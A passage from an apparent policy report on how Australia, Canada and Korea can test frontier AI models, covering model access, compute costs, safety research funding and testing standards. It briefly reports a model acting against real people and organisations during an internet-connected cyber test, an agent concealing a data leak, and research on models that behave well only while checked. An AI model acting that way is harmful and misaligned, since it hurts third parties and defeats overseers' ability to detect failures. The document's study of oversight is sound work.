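The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that nothing prevents a willing lab from sharing. In June, an order stopped Anthropic from serving any foreigner. In September, by most accounts, a request was enough. Britain has the best government testers outside the United States, but their quality made no visible difference to either decision. It could hardly have affected the June order, which had nothing to do with testing. An agency can lose access because of a dispute between a company and that company's government, even when the agency has no part in the dispute.

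Labs may also be increasingly able to replace a good public tester. The US government now reviews the leading closed models, and private assessors work inside two of the labs.

Supporters of the argument can cite the fact that Britain was reconnected. A minister has a better case when lobbying for an institute that the labs already use than for one they've never worked with. But Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its prime minister had met Trump two days before Politico's report. Australia and Canada belong to the same intelligence alliance, yet they had little or no early access to begin with. A single interruption and restoration can't show how much the institute's skill contributed.

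Skill probably helps an agency get access to models, and may help its government argue for restoring that access, but it gives no protection while the US government objects. Skill also lets an agency prepare tests while access is uncertain. The British institute probably built much of its Zero Energy range during such a period, so the test was ready when OpenAI supplied its new model in November.

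### Other routes to the same information

An agency without early access can learn about frontier models in several other ways. Most of them still depend on somebody's permission.

| Route | What it offers | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface after release | Behaviour with safeguards on | The company or the US government |
| Special access after release | Ability with safeguards off | The company or the US government |
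| Downloaded open-weight model | Full testing, on a model some months behind | Nobody, once the agency has a copy |
| Results from Britain or the United States | Findings the agency could not produce itself | The partner government, the company or the US government |
| Reports by assessors inside the labs | Evidence from internal records and unreleased models | The company, within the terms it has agreed |

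Government testing after a model's release can still influence a frontier lab, for example by leading it to investigate the model. In one of the British institute's tests, a hacking exercise with an open internet connection, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute published its report on 4 August, about two months after the model's release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), released in October alongside an independent report, examines the transcripts for what they reveal about the model.

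The institute needed special access because Mythos 5 was running without the public version's cyber safeguards. An agency with an ordinary account might never have seen the behaviour. Ordinary accounts can also lose access to a model, as happened in June when paying customers everywhere lost access to Fable. Open-weight models don't carry this risk.

Using British results is inexpensive and the most natural route for Australia, but it offers poor protection against losing access. If Britain lost access to the models, Australia would lose its second-hand information and its best adviser at the same time. The United States is a steadier source because it has the models, but its officials want to fix their own systems before sharing anything. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration did not publish the testing framework it finalised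 in August. Without that framework, a Canadian official who hears that a model has been through American review can't know which risks the review covered.

The newest route to model access is through private assessors. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

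These assessors have a level of access that even the British institute mostly lacks. But unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal right to that access. The company chose it and could decline to renew the arrangement. METR also doesn't have a public institute's access to state secrets.

It would be worth asking whether a middle power could send its own scientist to join them, since a secondment costs little and would teach an agency more than a year of reading published reports. But the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a Korean or Australian scientist working in San Francisco would also have lost access that evening.

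### What is left for a middle-power agency

METR and the British institute publish reports, so other agencies can avoid duplicating some of their work. A team of 30 has no reason to repeat a general test of whether a model deceives its operators when six people with access to the company's internal records have just done one. It could instead check whether the findings hold in its own language, or whether an attack that worked on a British cyber range would work against the control systems its own electricity companies use. The labs and their assessors are unlikely to run these checks for Canada.

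Some of the most useful requests would be easy for a company to grant. Australia's memorandum provides for separate arrangements, which it could use to ask Anthropic for access to a model with safeguards off once the model is on sale, standing permission to receive the British institute's findings, and notice before access ends. The US government could override all of these terms, but they would save the Australian institute from negotiating again for each new model.

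Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to rely less on privileged access. They suggest that it support private testing firms at home and research ways to verify claims about AI systems and trace what AI agents do. In their view, it is well placed to act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. The same argument could apply to Canada and Korea. But the proposal is for a much larger institute than theirs, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri already warn against overstretching it. Ministers also won't learn from this kind of research what next month's model can do to a hospital.

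Testers keep what they have learned from a model even if a company or government later withdraws the model. An agency that gets three weeks with a frontier model should therefore spend part of the time on things it will still have afterwards, such as a reusable test range, staff who have read the logs, and a baseline for measuring the next open-weight release.

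## Computing power and safety research

An agency that has built a test range or downloaded an open-weight model still needs "compute", the specialised processors that run AI models. Testing a model or studying its internals costs far less than training one at the frontier, so a country can comfortably afford that work even if it has no realistic prospect of frontier training. Yet governments often talk as if one large purchase of compute would meet every need.

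### Testing, studying and training

Testing a finished model is the cheapest of these activities. A closed model runs on its developer's machines, and the agency pays for the text that the model reads and writes. The agency may need little equipment of its own, such as a few servers for a simulated network. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British institute's hardest cyber range cost $168 and its fastest about $50.

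Studying the inside of a model takes more than access to a company's public interface, which returns only text. A researcher may want to see the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, or change some of them and observe the effect. Doing either requires a copy of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, on hardware the researcher controls.

The main constraint on running a large open model is memory. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's first joint exercise, fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more than ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. In practice, a researcher would rent two standard servers with eight processors each. At an assumed price of US$3 per processor-hour, running both servers day and night costs about US$35,000 a month. Some newer open models are several times larger, but newer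 processors also have more memory, so tens of thousands of dollars a month is a reasonable rough estimate.

Retraining all of a model's parameters, for instance to see whether extra training removes an unwanted behaviour, usually takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama would need about 6.5 terabytes, spread across more than 80 processors. Researchers often reduce the memory needed by adjusting only a small part of the model.

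California's threshold for a frontier developer is training a model with 10^26 operations. Suppose a processor has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in training. The run needs 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 processor-seconds, or about 70 million processor-hours. At US$3 an hour, it costs about US$210 million, and 10,000 processors would take more than nine months. This estimate covers one successful run at the threshold and excludes staff, data and failed experiments. OpenAI spent a total of US$19 billion on research and development in 2025.

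| Need | Whose machines | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test a closed model | The developer's | Tens to hundreds of US dollars per long run |
| Study an open-weight model | The agency's, a university's or a cloud company's | Tens of thousands of US dollars a month |
| Train a frontier model | A frontier lab's | Hundreds of millions of US dollars for one run, and billions a year for the company |

One threshold-sized training run costs as much as studying Llama for about 6,000 months, so the conclusion would hold even if the assumed prices were wrong by a factor of two or three.

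### What a hundred test runs cost

Suppose Australia's institute had a cyber range as hard as the British one and ran GPT-6.2 Astra on it 100 times. At the median price of $168 a run, the model use would cost $16,800, or roughly A$25,000. The actual bill could be somewhat higher, because a few very long runs raise the average without moving the median. The same 100 runs with the slower GPT-6 Astra, at $429 each, would cost about $43,000.

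Building the range costs far more. The British institute took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from an outside security firm. If five people worked on it full-time, each at A$250,000 a year including overheads, their time would have cost about A$520,000, roughly twenty times the price of the hundred runs. That excludes the firm's fee and the hours people spend reading logs. Model use is therefore a small part of the cost of this kind of work, most of which goes to staff and test environments.

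The expense also recurs. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had expected the range to last much longer, but two models solved it the first time the institute tried them, so the builders have to start on a harder one.

When a model gets stuck on a task, the run keeps costing money until the testers stop it, so a small agency will be tempted to stop early and may underestimate the model. The AI Security Institute has released optstop, free software that keeps a test running while the result is uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable enough. An agency can use it to save money on easy tasks and spend more on hard ones, which is better than setting the same low spending limit for every task.

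An institute with a few million dollars a year should therefore hire people who can build ranges before it buys processors.

### What the governments are buying

Canada has the most detailed public plans. In its *Program guide*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada offers up to about C$890 million over seven fiscal years, starting in 2026–27, to design, build and operate a public AI supercomputer. OpenAI spent about that much on research and development in twelve days of 2025. University researchers and companies doing research and development would share the supercomputer, which could let many research groups study open-weight models but will not produce a frontier model.

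Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* gives 1 June 2026 as the closing date for applications to build Canada's planned AI computing system. The target for significant service is 18 months after the government and the builder sign an agreement, so even if they sign in December 2026, the target date would be mid-2028. The guide also notes that prices for advanced processors have recently risen steeply, which will reduce how many the program's funding can buy.

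The programme's five core priorities are capacity, speed, room to grow, Canadian control and economic benefit. Work on the "safe, ethical, and responsible use of AI technologies" is eligible for support, along with a dozen other activities, but safety researchers get no priority.

Canada's other large programme, the C$1 billion AI Compute Access Fund, pays part of companies' cloud computing bills. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026) reports that applicants must have fewer than 500 employees, be developing an AI product or service and have a plan to sell it. These rules exclude university laboratories and the safety institute. By late November the fund had committed more than C$118 million to 89 companies, an average of C$1.3 million each. The recipients include a surveillance technology firm and a virtual healthcare platform.

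The fund pays up to 80 percent of the bill if the provider is "sovereign" and up to 50 percent otherwise. A sovereign provider must be incorporated, owned and run in Canada, and must make its decisions and keep the data there (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*). In the fund's first phase, customers of a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary could get the same subsidy as customers of a Canadian firm. The stricter rule makes sense after Washington cut off two American models in June 2026. But the rule covers only the machines. A Canadian-owned data centre can't run Claude or GPT unless the model's American developer supplies a copy, so in an emergency it would run open-weight or Canadian models.

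In its November budget, the government also promised to help Canadian AI companies obtain 500 megawatts of computing, measured by the electricity it draws. Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity, according to BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). Small companies struggle to reserve any of it because builders prefer large foreign customers with good credit. Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab said that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". The government plans to guarantee buyers for the new capacity so that builders can borrow against it.

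If each processor uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 500 megawatts would run about 330,000 of them. Working together, they could reach California's threshold in about nine days. The pledge is therefore substantial, and it shows how quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated. But the government intends to spread the capacity over many companies and probably several years, and none of those companies has a frontier lab's research staff.

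Two smaller items could matter more to a safety institute. *Canadian sovereign AI*, an online summary of the national computing strategy, lists a modest sum for a secure facility that the National Research Council and Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, will manage. Testers who work with details of weapons or unpatched software flaws need such a facility. In October, McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* that Canada is also joining Europe's shared supercomputer programme.

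Korea has bought processors on a larger scale and given many of them to companies. In October 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, announced that the Korean government would deploy more than 50,000 of them through domestic cloud companies, beginning with about 13,000. In 2025 the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information separately ordered a supercomputer with more than 8,000 Nvidia processors for scientists to use. Money Today reported that three developers, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, remain in the national-model competition, which also uses public processors for training.

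Australia relies mainly on computers it built for general scientific research. The National Computational Infrastructure in Canberra and the Pawsey centre in Perth serve climate modellers, astronomers and others, who compete for computing time on the merit of their proposals. CSIRO also runs its own cluster, Virga, with several hundred Nvidia H100 processors. Virga is far too small to train a frontier model, but sixteen of its processors could hold Llama 3.1 405B in memory, so CSIRO could already study large open models if it gave the work priority.

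None of the three governments appears to have reserved a share of these machines for safety research. In Canada, the clearest case of computing set aside for safety research is the British-led Alignment Project, which gives its Canadian grant holders specialised computing as well as money.

### The push to train frontier models in Australia

In September 2026, Australian officials told a parliamentary inquiry that the country should urgently let companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their models locally (Information Age, *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia*, 2026). The main legal obstacle is copyright, because companies currently need permission to train models in Australia on Australian content. The government is considering an exception for companies that sign deals with a substantial number of rights holders.

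The officials wanted different things. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, said her agency already had access to the most advanced models available, but that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI officer, didn't want the armed forces to depend on technology that someone overseas could switch off. Cameron Gifford, from the prime minister's department, hoped for "access and influence" with the companies. Helen Wilson, from the industry department, wanted to attract talented Australians back from California.

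Bradshaw's and Crozier's worries are about hosting rather than training. Hosting means running a finished model, in this case on machines in Australia. A company can host a model in Sydney that it trained in Texas. It can also train one in Sydney, copy the parameters to California in a few hours and keep no copy in Australia. Local hosting would keep a model available if an undersea cable broke. It would protect the armed forces from a foreign shutdown of the model only if they had their own copy and could run it without the developer's permission. They can already do that with an open-weight model, though it would be some months behind the frontier.

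A local data centre wouldn't put a model beyond American law either. An American company that trained a model in Australia would probably have to obey an order like the one that cut off foreigners in June 2026. Australians might then be providing security and power for a data centre without being allowed to use the model it held.

Gifford's hope has a better basis, because a company with billions of dollars of equipment in Australia has something to lose there and will take a call from the Australian police. Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department made a similar point about copyright. She said that Australian writers and artists now have very little control over how companies use their work, and that training models in Australia could give the government more say over the terms.

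Local training would not by itself give the AI Safety Institute anything to test. Bradshaw suggested that companies could be forced to provide early access, but that would take a law or a contract, which could also cover models trained elsewhere. She also said that her agency learned about misbehaving AI agents largely from the media and from voluntary conversations. A duty to report incidents would fix that more directly than a data centre would. For safety researchers, the most valuable part of a training site would probably be access to the partly trained copies of a model that developers save during training, which would let researchers see when a dangerous ability first appears. A government that wants those copies has to ask for them before construction starts.

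### What the research money pays for

The research budgets are tiny compared with the computing budgets. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR, the Canadian research charity, spent C$2.4 million on twelve projects in 2025, an average of C$200,000 each. If CIFAR's C$27 million covers five years, it spent less than half the average yearly budget, which is normal for a programme that is still starting up.

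Most of the 2025 projects CIFAR has publicised deal with everyday harms from AI products already in wide use. One is developing a system to help charities and community groups detect coordinated disinformation. Another looks at the risks of companion chatbots to vulnerable users. A third assessed the reliability and accuracy of eleven leading models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada told the minister that the two longer projects, which began in November 2025, concern fake evidence in the justice system and models that work badly for speakers of minority dialects. People in Canada face these problems today, but solving any of them would do little to stop a model from helping with a weapon or escaping its operator's control.

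The Alignment Project addresses those frontier risks much more directly. Britain's AI Security Institute leads this international funding coalition, which pays for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Canada is contributing C$1 million. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000, which leaves enough to extend only two of the four.

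Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is working on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester therefore needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model fails once in a million conversations, the tester needs about three million tests. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail about 100 times daily.

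Statisticians in other fields estimate rare failure rates by testing where failures are concentrated. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain kind of jailbreak, and the model fails on 1 percent of those. The overall failure rate is then one in a million. A tester who tries 1,000 of those jailbreaks should see about ten failures, and can multiply 1 percent by 1/10,000 to get the overall rate. This takes a thousand tests instead of three million. But the tester has to know which conversations are dangerous and how common they are, and the developer has the best data on both. Even so, a good method for estimating such rates would help anyone comparing two models or writing a safety standard.

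Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, asks whether corrective training after release can be trusted. A deployed model may start to exploit loopholes in its instructions, or behave well only while someone is checking. Developers can train it further on examples of good behaviour, but this may only hide the problem. Kong's statistical framework should help establish whether such training is enough or whether models need more basic safeguards. The question suits a public funder because a clear negative answer would be awkward for the labs.

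Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others do, to look for provable limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together. A proof holds only if the agents fit its assumptions, and language models may not. Yonatan Kahn, a Toronto physicist, generates artificial data from particle physics. Because he knows exactly what produced the data, he can check whether a model has learned the underlying quantities or only surface patterns. This is basic science, and any benefit for safety is some way off.

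The National Research Council's thirteen projects cover both frontier and everyday subjects, and the government has not published their individual budgets.

Australia and Canada jointly lead the Network's research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, audio and video. Their main product so far is a shared research agenda from July 2025, which sets out questions rather than results. This research has more funding than alignment does. According to the American standards agency's fact sheet for the Network's launch in 2024, Australia committed A$2.2 million a year to it through CSIRO, and Korea committed US$7.2 million over four years. Governments may have agreed on this topic first because fraud with fake voices and images affects many people and voters understand it.

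The Australian institute's first publication, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., August 2026), examines what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations deal with each other. For example, a shop's ordering agent and a supplier's pricing agent could each pass their own company's tests but together push orders and prices up until someone notices, and neither company could read the other's logs. The report maps a selection of these risks, the available controls, and who can apply them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that no organisation can fully see or manage these risks on its own.

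Reid and several of the same colleagues work at the Gradient Institute, which had already studied groups of agents inside a single environment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) presents that work. It identifies six ways such groups fail and finds that their risks differ fundamentally from those of a single agent, so testing each agent separately is not enough. The newer report matters to frontier safety because the strongest agents run on frontier models, though most people who could use it work at companies that deploy agents rather than at the labs.

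CSIRO's project on human oversight, which Charlton launched in July, is too new to have results. A supervisor who relies on an agent's own summaries will miss failures like the concealed data leak in the Korea–Singapore test, but one who checks every action loses most of the benefit of having an agent. Research that finds a workable level of checking between these extremes would be useful with any model, including the strongest.

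| Research | Public funding | Mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures, corrective training, game theory for agents | C$165,000 each for a year | Frontier risks |
| Learning from physics data | C$165,000 for a year | Basic science |
| Disinformation, companion chatbots, court evidence, dialects, reliability | Part of CIFAR's C$2.4m | Everyday harms |
| National Research Council: agents and evaluations | Not published by project | Frontier risks |
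| National Research Council: deepfakes and robotics | Not published by project | Everyday harms |
| Synthetic content | A$2.2m a year (Australia), US$7.2m over four years (Korea) | Everyday harms |
| Interacting agents | Not stated | Both |
| Human oversight | Not stated | Both |

### Does safety research still need a frontier lab?

Public funders in all three countries are betting that researchers outside the frontier labs can still do important safety work. That looks more likely than it did a few years ago, mostly because of open-weight models. The best of these trail closed models in hacking ability by only four to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that they are also much cheaper to run. A team in Edmonton can study such a model's internals, retrain it and publish everything without signing an agreement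 with the developer. Some of the research hardly depends on which model is used. Jiang's rare-event statistics, for example, should apply to next year's models as well as last year's.

The main objection to studying weaker models is that the results may not carry over to the strongest ones. A behaviour that appears only above a certain level of ability can't be studied in a model below that level. Researchers studying GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have learned little about how its successor broke into the British institute's hardest range.

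Slow research adds to the lag behind the frontier. A one-year project that starts with an open model four to seven months behind the frontier, and stays with it, will finish 16 to 19 months behind. The team can switch models halfway, but then it has to repeat its earlier experiments.

Another limit of open weights is that researchers usually cannot see the training data or the decisions behind the finished parameters. They can therefore show that a model deceives its user more easily than they can show which part of its training caused the deception. A developer needs to know the cause to prevent the behaviour in the next model.

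How much this objection matters depends on the research question. Outside researchers with an open model and a modest budget can do first-rate work on methods of measurement, statistical limits and ways of supervising agents. But they have no good substitute for the newest model itself when studying what it can do, or whether it behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. Most alignment research falls between these cases, because a method has to work on the strongest models to be worth much but can be developed on weaker ones first. A sensible team would try its method on several open models of increasing ability. If the method works less well as the models get stronger, the team should not expect it to work at the frontier. If it works equally well on all of them, the team has a reason to ask a lab for a few weeks with a stronger model, and a specific experiment to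 propose.

Keeping researchers is harder than downloading models. A grant of C$165,000 might support a professor's small group for a year, but a student who does well on it can expect a far better offer from a lab. A researcher who takes a useful method to a lab may still do more good there than at home. Movement in the other direction is also valuable. Wilson told the inquiry that Australia's institute had already hired Australians working in Silicon Valley, even though no frontier models were trained locally. Such recruits know how labs build and test their models, and in a small institute even two or three of them could change which experiments their colleagues think are worth running.

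## Technical standards

A good testing method is of limited use abroad if every institute applies it differently. In the Network's first joint exercise, scores on the same maths problems differed partly because the institutes set different limits on the length of the model's working. A *technical standard* settles such choices in advance. It is a published description of how to do, measure or name something, approved by a recognised body through a formal procedure.

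Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract obliges companies to follow them. (The "AI Standards" that Australia's government plans to make mandatory are legal duties, despite their name.) Guidelines are also voluntary, but organisations can issue them without a formal vote, and they usually offer advice rather than requirements that an auditor could check. Software can standardise a practice without any document, because everyone who runs the same program starts with the same default settings.

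### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The best-established forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations in Geneva. It had 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). One national standards body represents each country, and all participating bodies have an equal vote.

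A full international standard goes through five main steps:

1. A national body or another recognised proposer submits a project, nominates a leader and supplies a first draft or an outline. The committee's members then vote for three months. According to ISO, at least five of them must actively support the project and nominate experts to work on it.
2. Those experts form a working group, or join an existing one, and write a working draft.
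3. The committee's members comment on the draft, in several rounds if necessary, until they agree on the technical content.
4. All of ISO's national members get 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative, as ISO (2020) explains in a handbook for committee staff.
5. The standard goes to publication, unless the committee's leaders want a further vote on a final draft.

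Under ISO/IEC rules (2026), an idea can spend up to 24 months as a preliminary item before anyone formally proposes it. The organisations then automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, though the committee can ask for up to 12 more. A project can therefore take five years to reach its final vote without an extension.

This procedure favours countries that send experts, because the experts settle most of the wording before the national votes and the proposer's nominee usually leads the work. Ireland has no frontier lab, yet ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) appointed Irish convenors to two of its working groups for 2025 to 2027. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, also lists convenors from Japan, Italy and South Africa. Project leaders have to set aside their national positions, so a country mainly gains a say in which problems the standard covers and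 which methods it presents as normal.

Frontier countries also have influence. The American standards institute runs SC 42's secretariat, and large companies can easily pay their staff to attend meetings, which take a lot of time. A single working group held 41 teleconferences between April and October 2024, according to slides from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, although these covered many projects and no expert would have needed to join them all. At the A$250,000 a year assumed earlier, an Australian expert who spent half of each year on a five-year project would cost A$625,000. That is somewhat more than the estimated cost of staff time for the British institute's hardest cyber range.

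### Korea's standard for testing AI

ETRI, the Korean research agency, has gone through the whole standards process with *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025). The agency says the work took more than five years. National bodies voted on the final draft between 9 June and 4 August 2025, and ISO and IEC published the document that November as TS 42119-2. It is a technical specification, which is used for subjects that aren't yet ready for a full international standard.

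Jeon Jong Hong, an ETRI researcher, proposed the project and edited it with Stuart Reid, a software testing specialist. ETRI presents the result as proof that Korea has become a "first mover" in AI standards. Korea led the drafting, but the document came from a joint working group of the AI and software committees. The parent committee lists two convenors for that group, Reid and Adam Smith, both from the British national body. Reid also works for a testing company that began as an ETRI start-up, so he may gain business if the standard is widely adopted.

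The specification adapts an existing series of software testing standards to AI. Testers identify what could go wrong with a system, then choose tests based on how serious each risk is. For a system that reads chest X-rays, a data quality test would check whether the training images represent the hospital's patients, and a bias test would check whether the system misses more disease in women than in men. In an adversarial test, testers would alter images slightly to provoke mistakes. Drift testing repeats the measurements after the hospital has started using the system, since a new scanner or a change in the patients could make it less accurate.

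ETRI developed the document through two projects on international standards for AI medical devices, within a programme supported by Korea's food and drug safety ministry, so a hospital example suits it. The most practical lesson for Australia or Canada may be that a research agency with no frontier model can enter AI standards work through a field it already knows.

The same origin limits the specification's usefulness for frontier safety. Its table of contents has a heading for knowledge engineering systems, an older kind of AI in which people write the rules, but none for dangerous capabilities, AI agents or models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Many of the data quality tests would also require access to training data, which frontier labs don't show even to the British institute.

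ISO and IEC left red teaming and generative AI to other parts of the series. Jeon is also editing the red-teaming part, which started in March 2025 and should be ready in December 2027. Singapore is promoting the part on generative AI, which builds on the country's own testing tools. In April 2026 it hosted a week-long SC 42 meeting where more than 35 national bodies were due to discuss the proposal, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The draft covers systems that take in text and produce text, according to ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*. An agent that moves money or changes files would need further tests.

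There is some evidence of uptake. Sweden's standards body adopted the Korean-led specification unchanged, as SIS's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) shows. SGS, a large testing and certification company, advertised it in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), presumably because it expects customers to pay for tests. Neither example shows that anyone has used it on a frontier model. ETRI describes it as supplying the test methods that Korea's AI Basic Act and the European Union's AI Act call for. This overstates its role in Europe, where the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards meant to support the EU Act.

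### The Network's quicker guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works much faster because its members don't hold formal national votes. They published a list of points they agreed on in February 2026 and completed a full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by July. The work took twenty months, even counting from the first joint exercise in November 2024. The document is intended for outside evaluators who run existing tests and use software, often another AI model, to score the answers.

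To make results comparable, the members distinguish how a model produces an answer from how evaluators judge it. Evaluators should always judge different models' answers by the same criteria and with the same graders. Whether they should also give every model the same instructions depends on what they want to find out. An evaluator testing which model does best with a hospital's standard instructions should keep those instructions fixed, but one testing the best each model can do should adapt them, because instructions that suit one model may hold another back.

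Testers who adapt instructions risk fooling themselves. Suppose a tester tries 20 versions of the instructions on 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50 percent with every version. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high, so the tester will report a success rate of about 59 percent, even though the model would score about 50 percent on new questions. In practice the inflation would be smaller, since the versions share the same questions.

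The Network's remedy is to divide the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators use two to five questions for a first look at how the model behaves, and 70 to 80 percent of the total to adjust the instructions and settings. They use the remaining 20 to 30 percent only once, for the result they report. Members say that failing to separate the questions this way is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

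Splitting a benchmark between adjusting the instructions and final testing makes the result less precise, which small agencies will notice. A benchmark of 200 questions leaves only about 50 for the final test, which doubles the standard error from 3.5 to 7 percentage points. A hacking benchmark with 40 tasks would leave about ten. The members describe their percentages as a rule of thumb and note that the absolute size of the sets matters more. For a small benchmark, it might be better to adjust the instructions on a different but similar set of tasks and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

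The members want evaluators to log everything the model received and produced, the grader's record, the model's version, the company that hosted it, the exact test code and all the settings. The host matters because the same open-weight model can have different capabilities when run by different companies, for instance if one has compressed it to save memory. An agency that runs the model itself can also reduce its capabilities by mistake. Comparing its results on a few questions with the developer's published scores should reveal the worst cases before the agency pays for a full run.

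This advice is useful, but it doesn't cover the tests that matter most at the frontier. Members left out how to build a new test, how to interpret the results, attempts to break safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of agents, which are their next subject. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) credits the department's AI Safety Institute with a contribution but doesn't specify what the institute contributed.

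Members have addressed some of the remaining questions in separate posts. Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and methods but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or let developers train on the answers. According to UK AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

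A fast process also favours whoever already has a draft. The Network's document builds on AI 800-2, a draft guide from NIST, the American standards agency, and refers readers to it for detail at almost every step. NIST hopes the guide will also inform purchasing decisions. A middle power that wanted to change the Network's document would have had to influence the American draft or persuade the other members to depart from it. ISO's slower procedure at least let Korea write the first version.

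### Inspect, a standard in the form of software

The British institute made its testing program, Inspect, free to use and modify in May 2024. AISI reports that more than 240 people have contributed to the program and that a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then abandoned its own software and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has also built its testing platform on Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators already use the program, including in the United States, and think it could become the industry standard if the British government keeps supporting it.

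Unlike a specification, Inspect spreads because it saves testing teams months of work, with comparability as a side benefit. When two institutes run the same version of a test in Inspect, they share the code that presents the questions and scores the answers, so they are less likely to get different results and spend weeks looking for the cause. In July 2026 the institute also released its Engineering Playbook, which explains how to contain dangerous test runs, control costs and host large open-weight models.

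Institutes that share a program also share its errors, so a mistake in the scoring code may lead ten of them to the same wrong result. When Korea and Singapore agreed about how one model handled private data, the result was more convincing because they had built separate systems. Institutes that adopt Inspect would benefit from repeating their most important findings on different software, such as Singapore's Moonshot, which the Network's guidance mentions alongside Inspect.

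Inspect gives Britain influence that doesn't depend on the labs. When the White House interrupted the institute's access to new models in September 2026, nobody had to stop using Inspect. Other institutes can keep and modify their copies even if Britain stops paying for development, though someone would then have to maintain them.

### Three ways for institutes to cooperate

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* made an early case for giving the institutes a role in setting standards. Institutes have technical staff, government backing and contacts abroad, while the organisations that represent countries at ISO mostly lack deep expertise in AI and may rely too heavily on industry. The paper describes three groupings and rates each on speed, expertise and legitimacy, meaning whether a wide range of countries and interests would trust the result.

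| Who would write the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | The Network, with a slightly different membership, issued voluntary guidance in 2026 |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | No joint standard between their institutes |
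| All countries in ISO and IEC, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Korea led one specification and Singapore is promoting another |

The paper was right about how quickly the group would work but less accurate about what it would write. It suggested that like-minded countries set safety thresholds for frontier models, but the Network has kept to testing methods. Members can agree on how to keep logs without agreeing on how much danger is acceptable, and a threshold would have forced several of them to take a position on American companies' products.

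China and the United States write AI standards together in SC 42, where each leads a working group. Although SC 42 is slow, it is more valuable than the ratings suggest because it is the only one of the three forums where the two frontier countries are currently working on common texts.

The paper predicted that safety institutes would take part in ISO mainly by advising their national bodies. In Korea, however, ETRI's standards researchers had been working on their specification for about four years before the agency's safety institute opened. The paper also treats the three groupings as complementary and suggests that the quick group could later submit its work to SC 42. The July guidance would be an obvious candidate.

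### How a voluntary standard gains force

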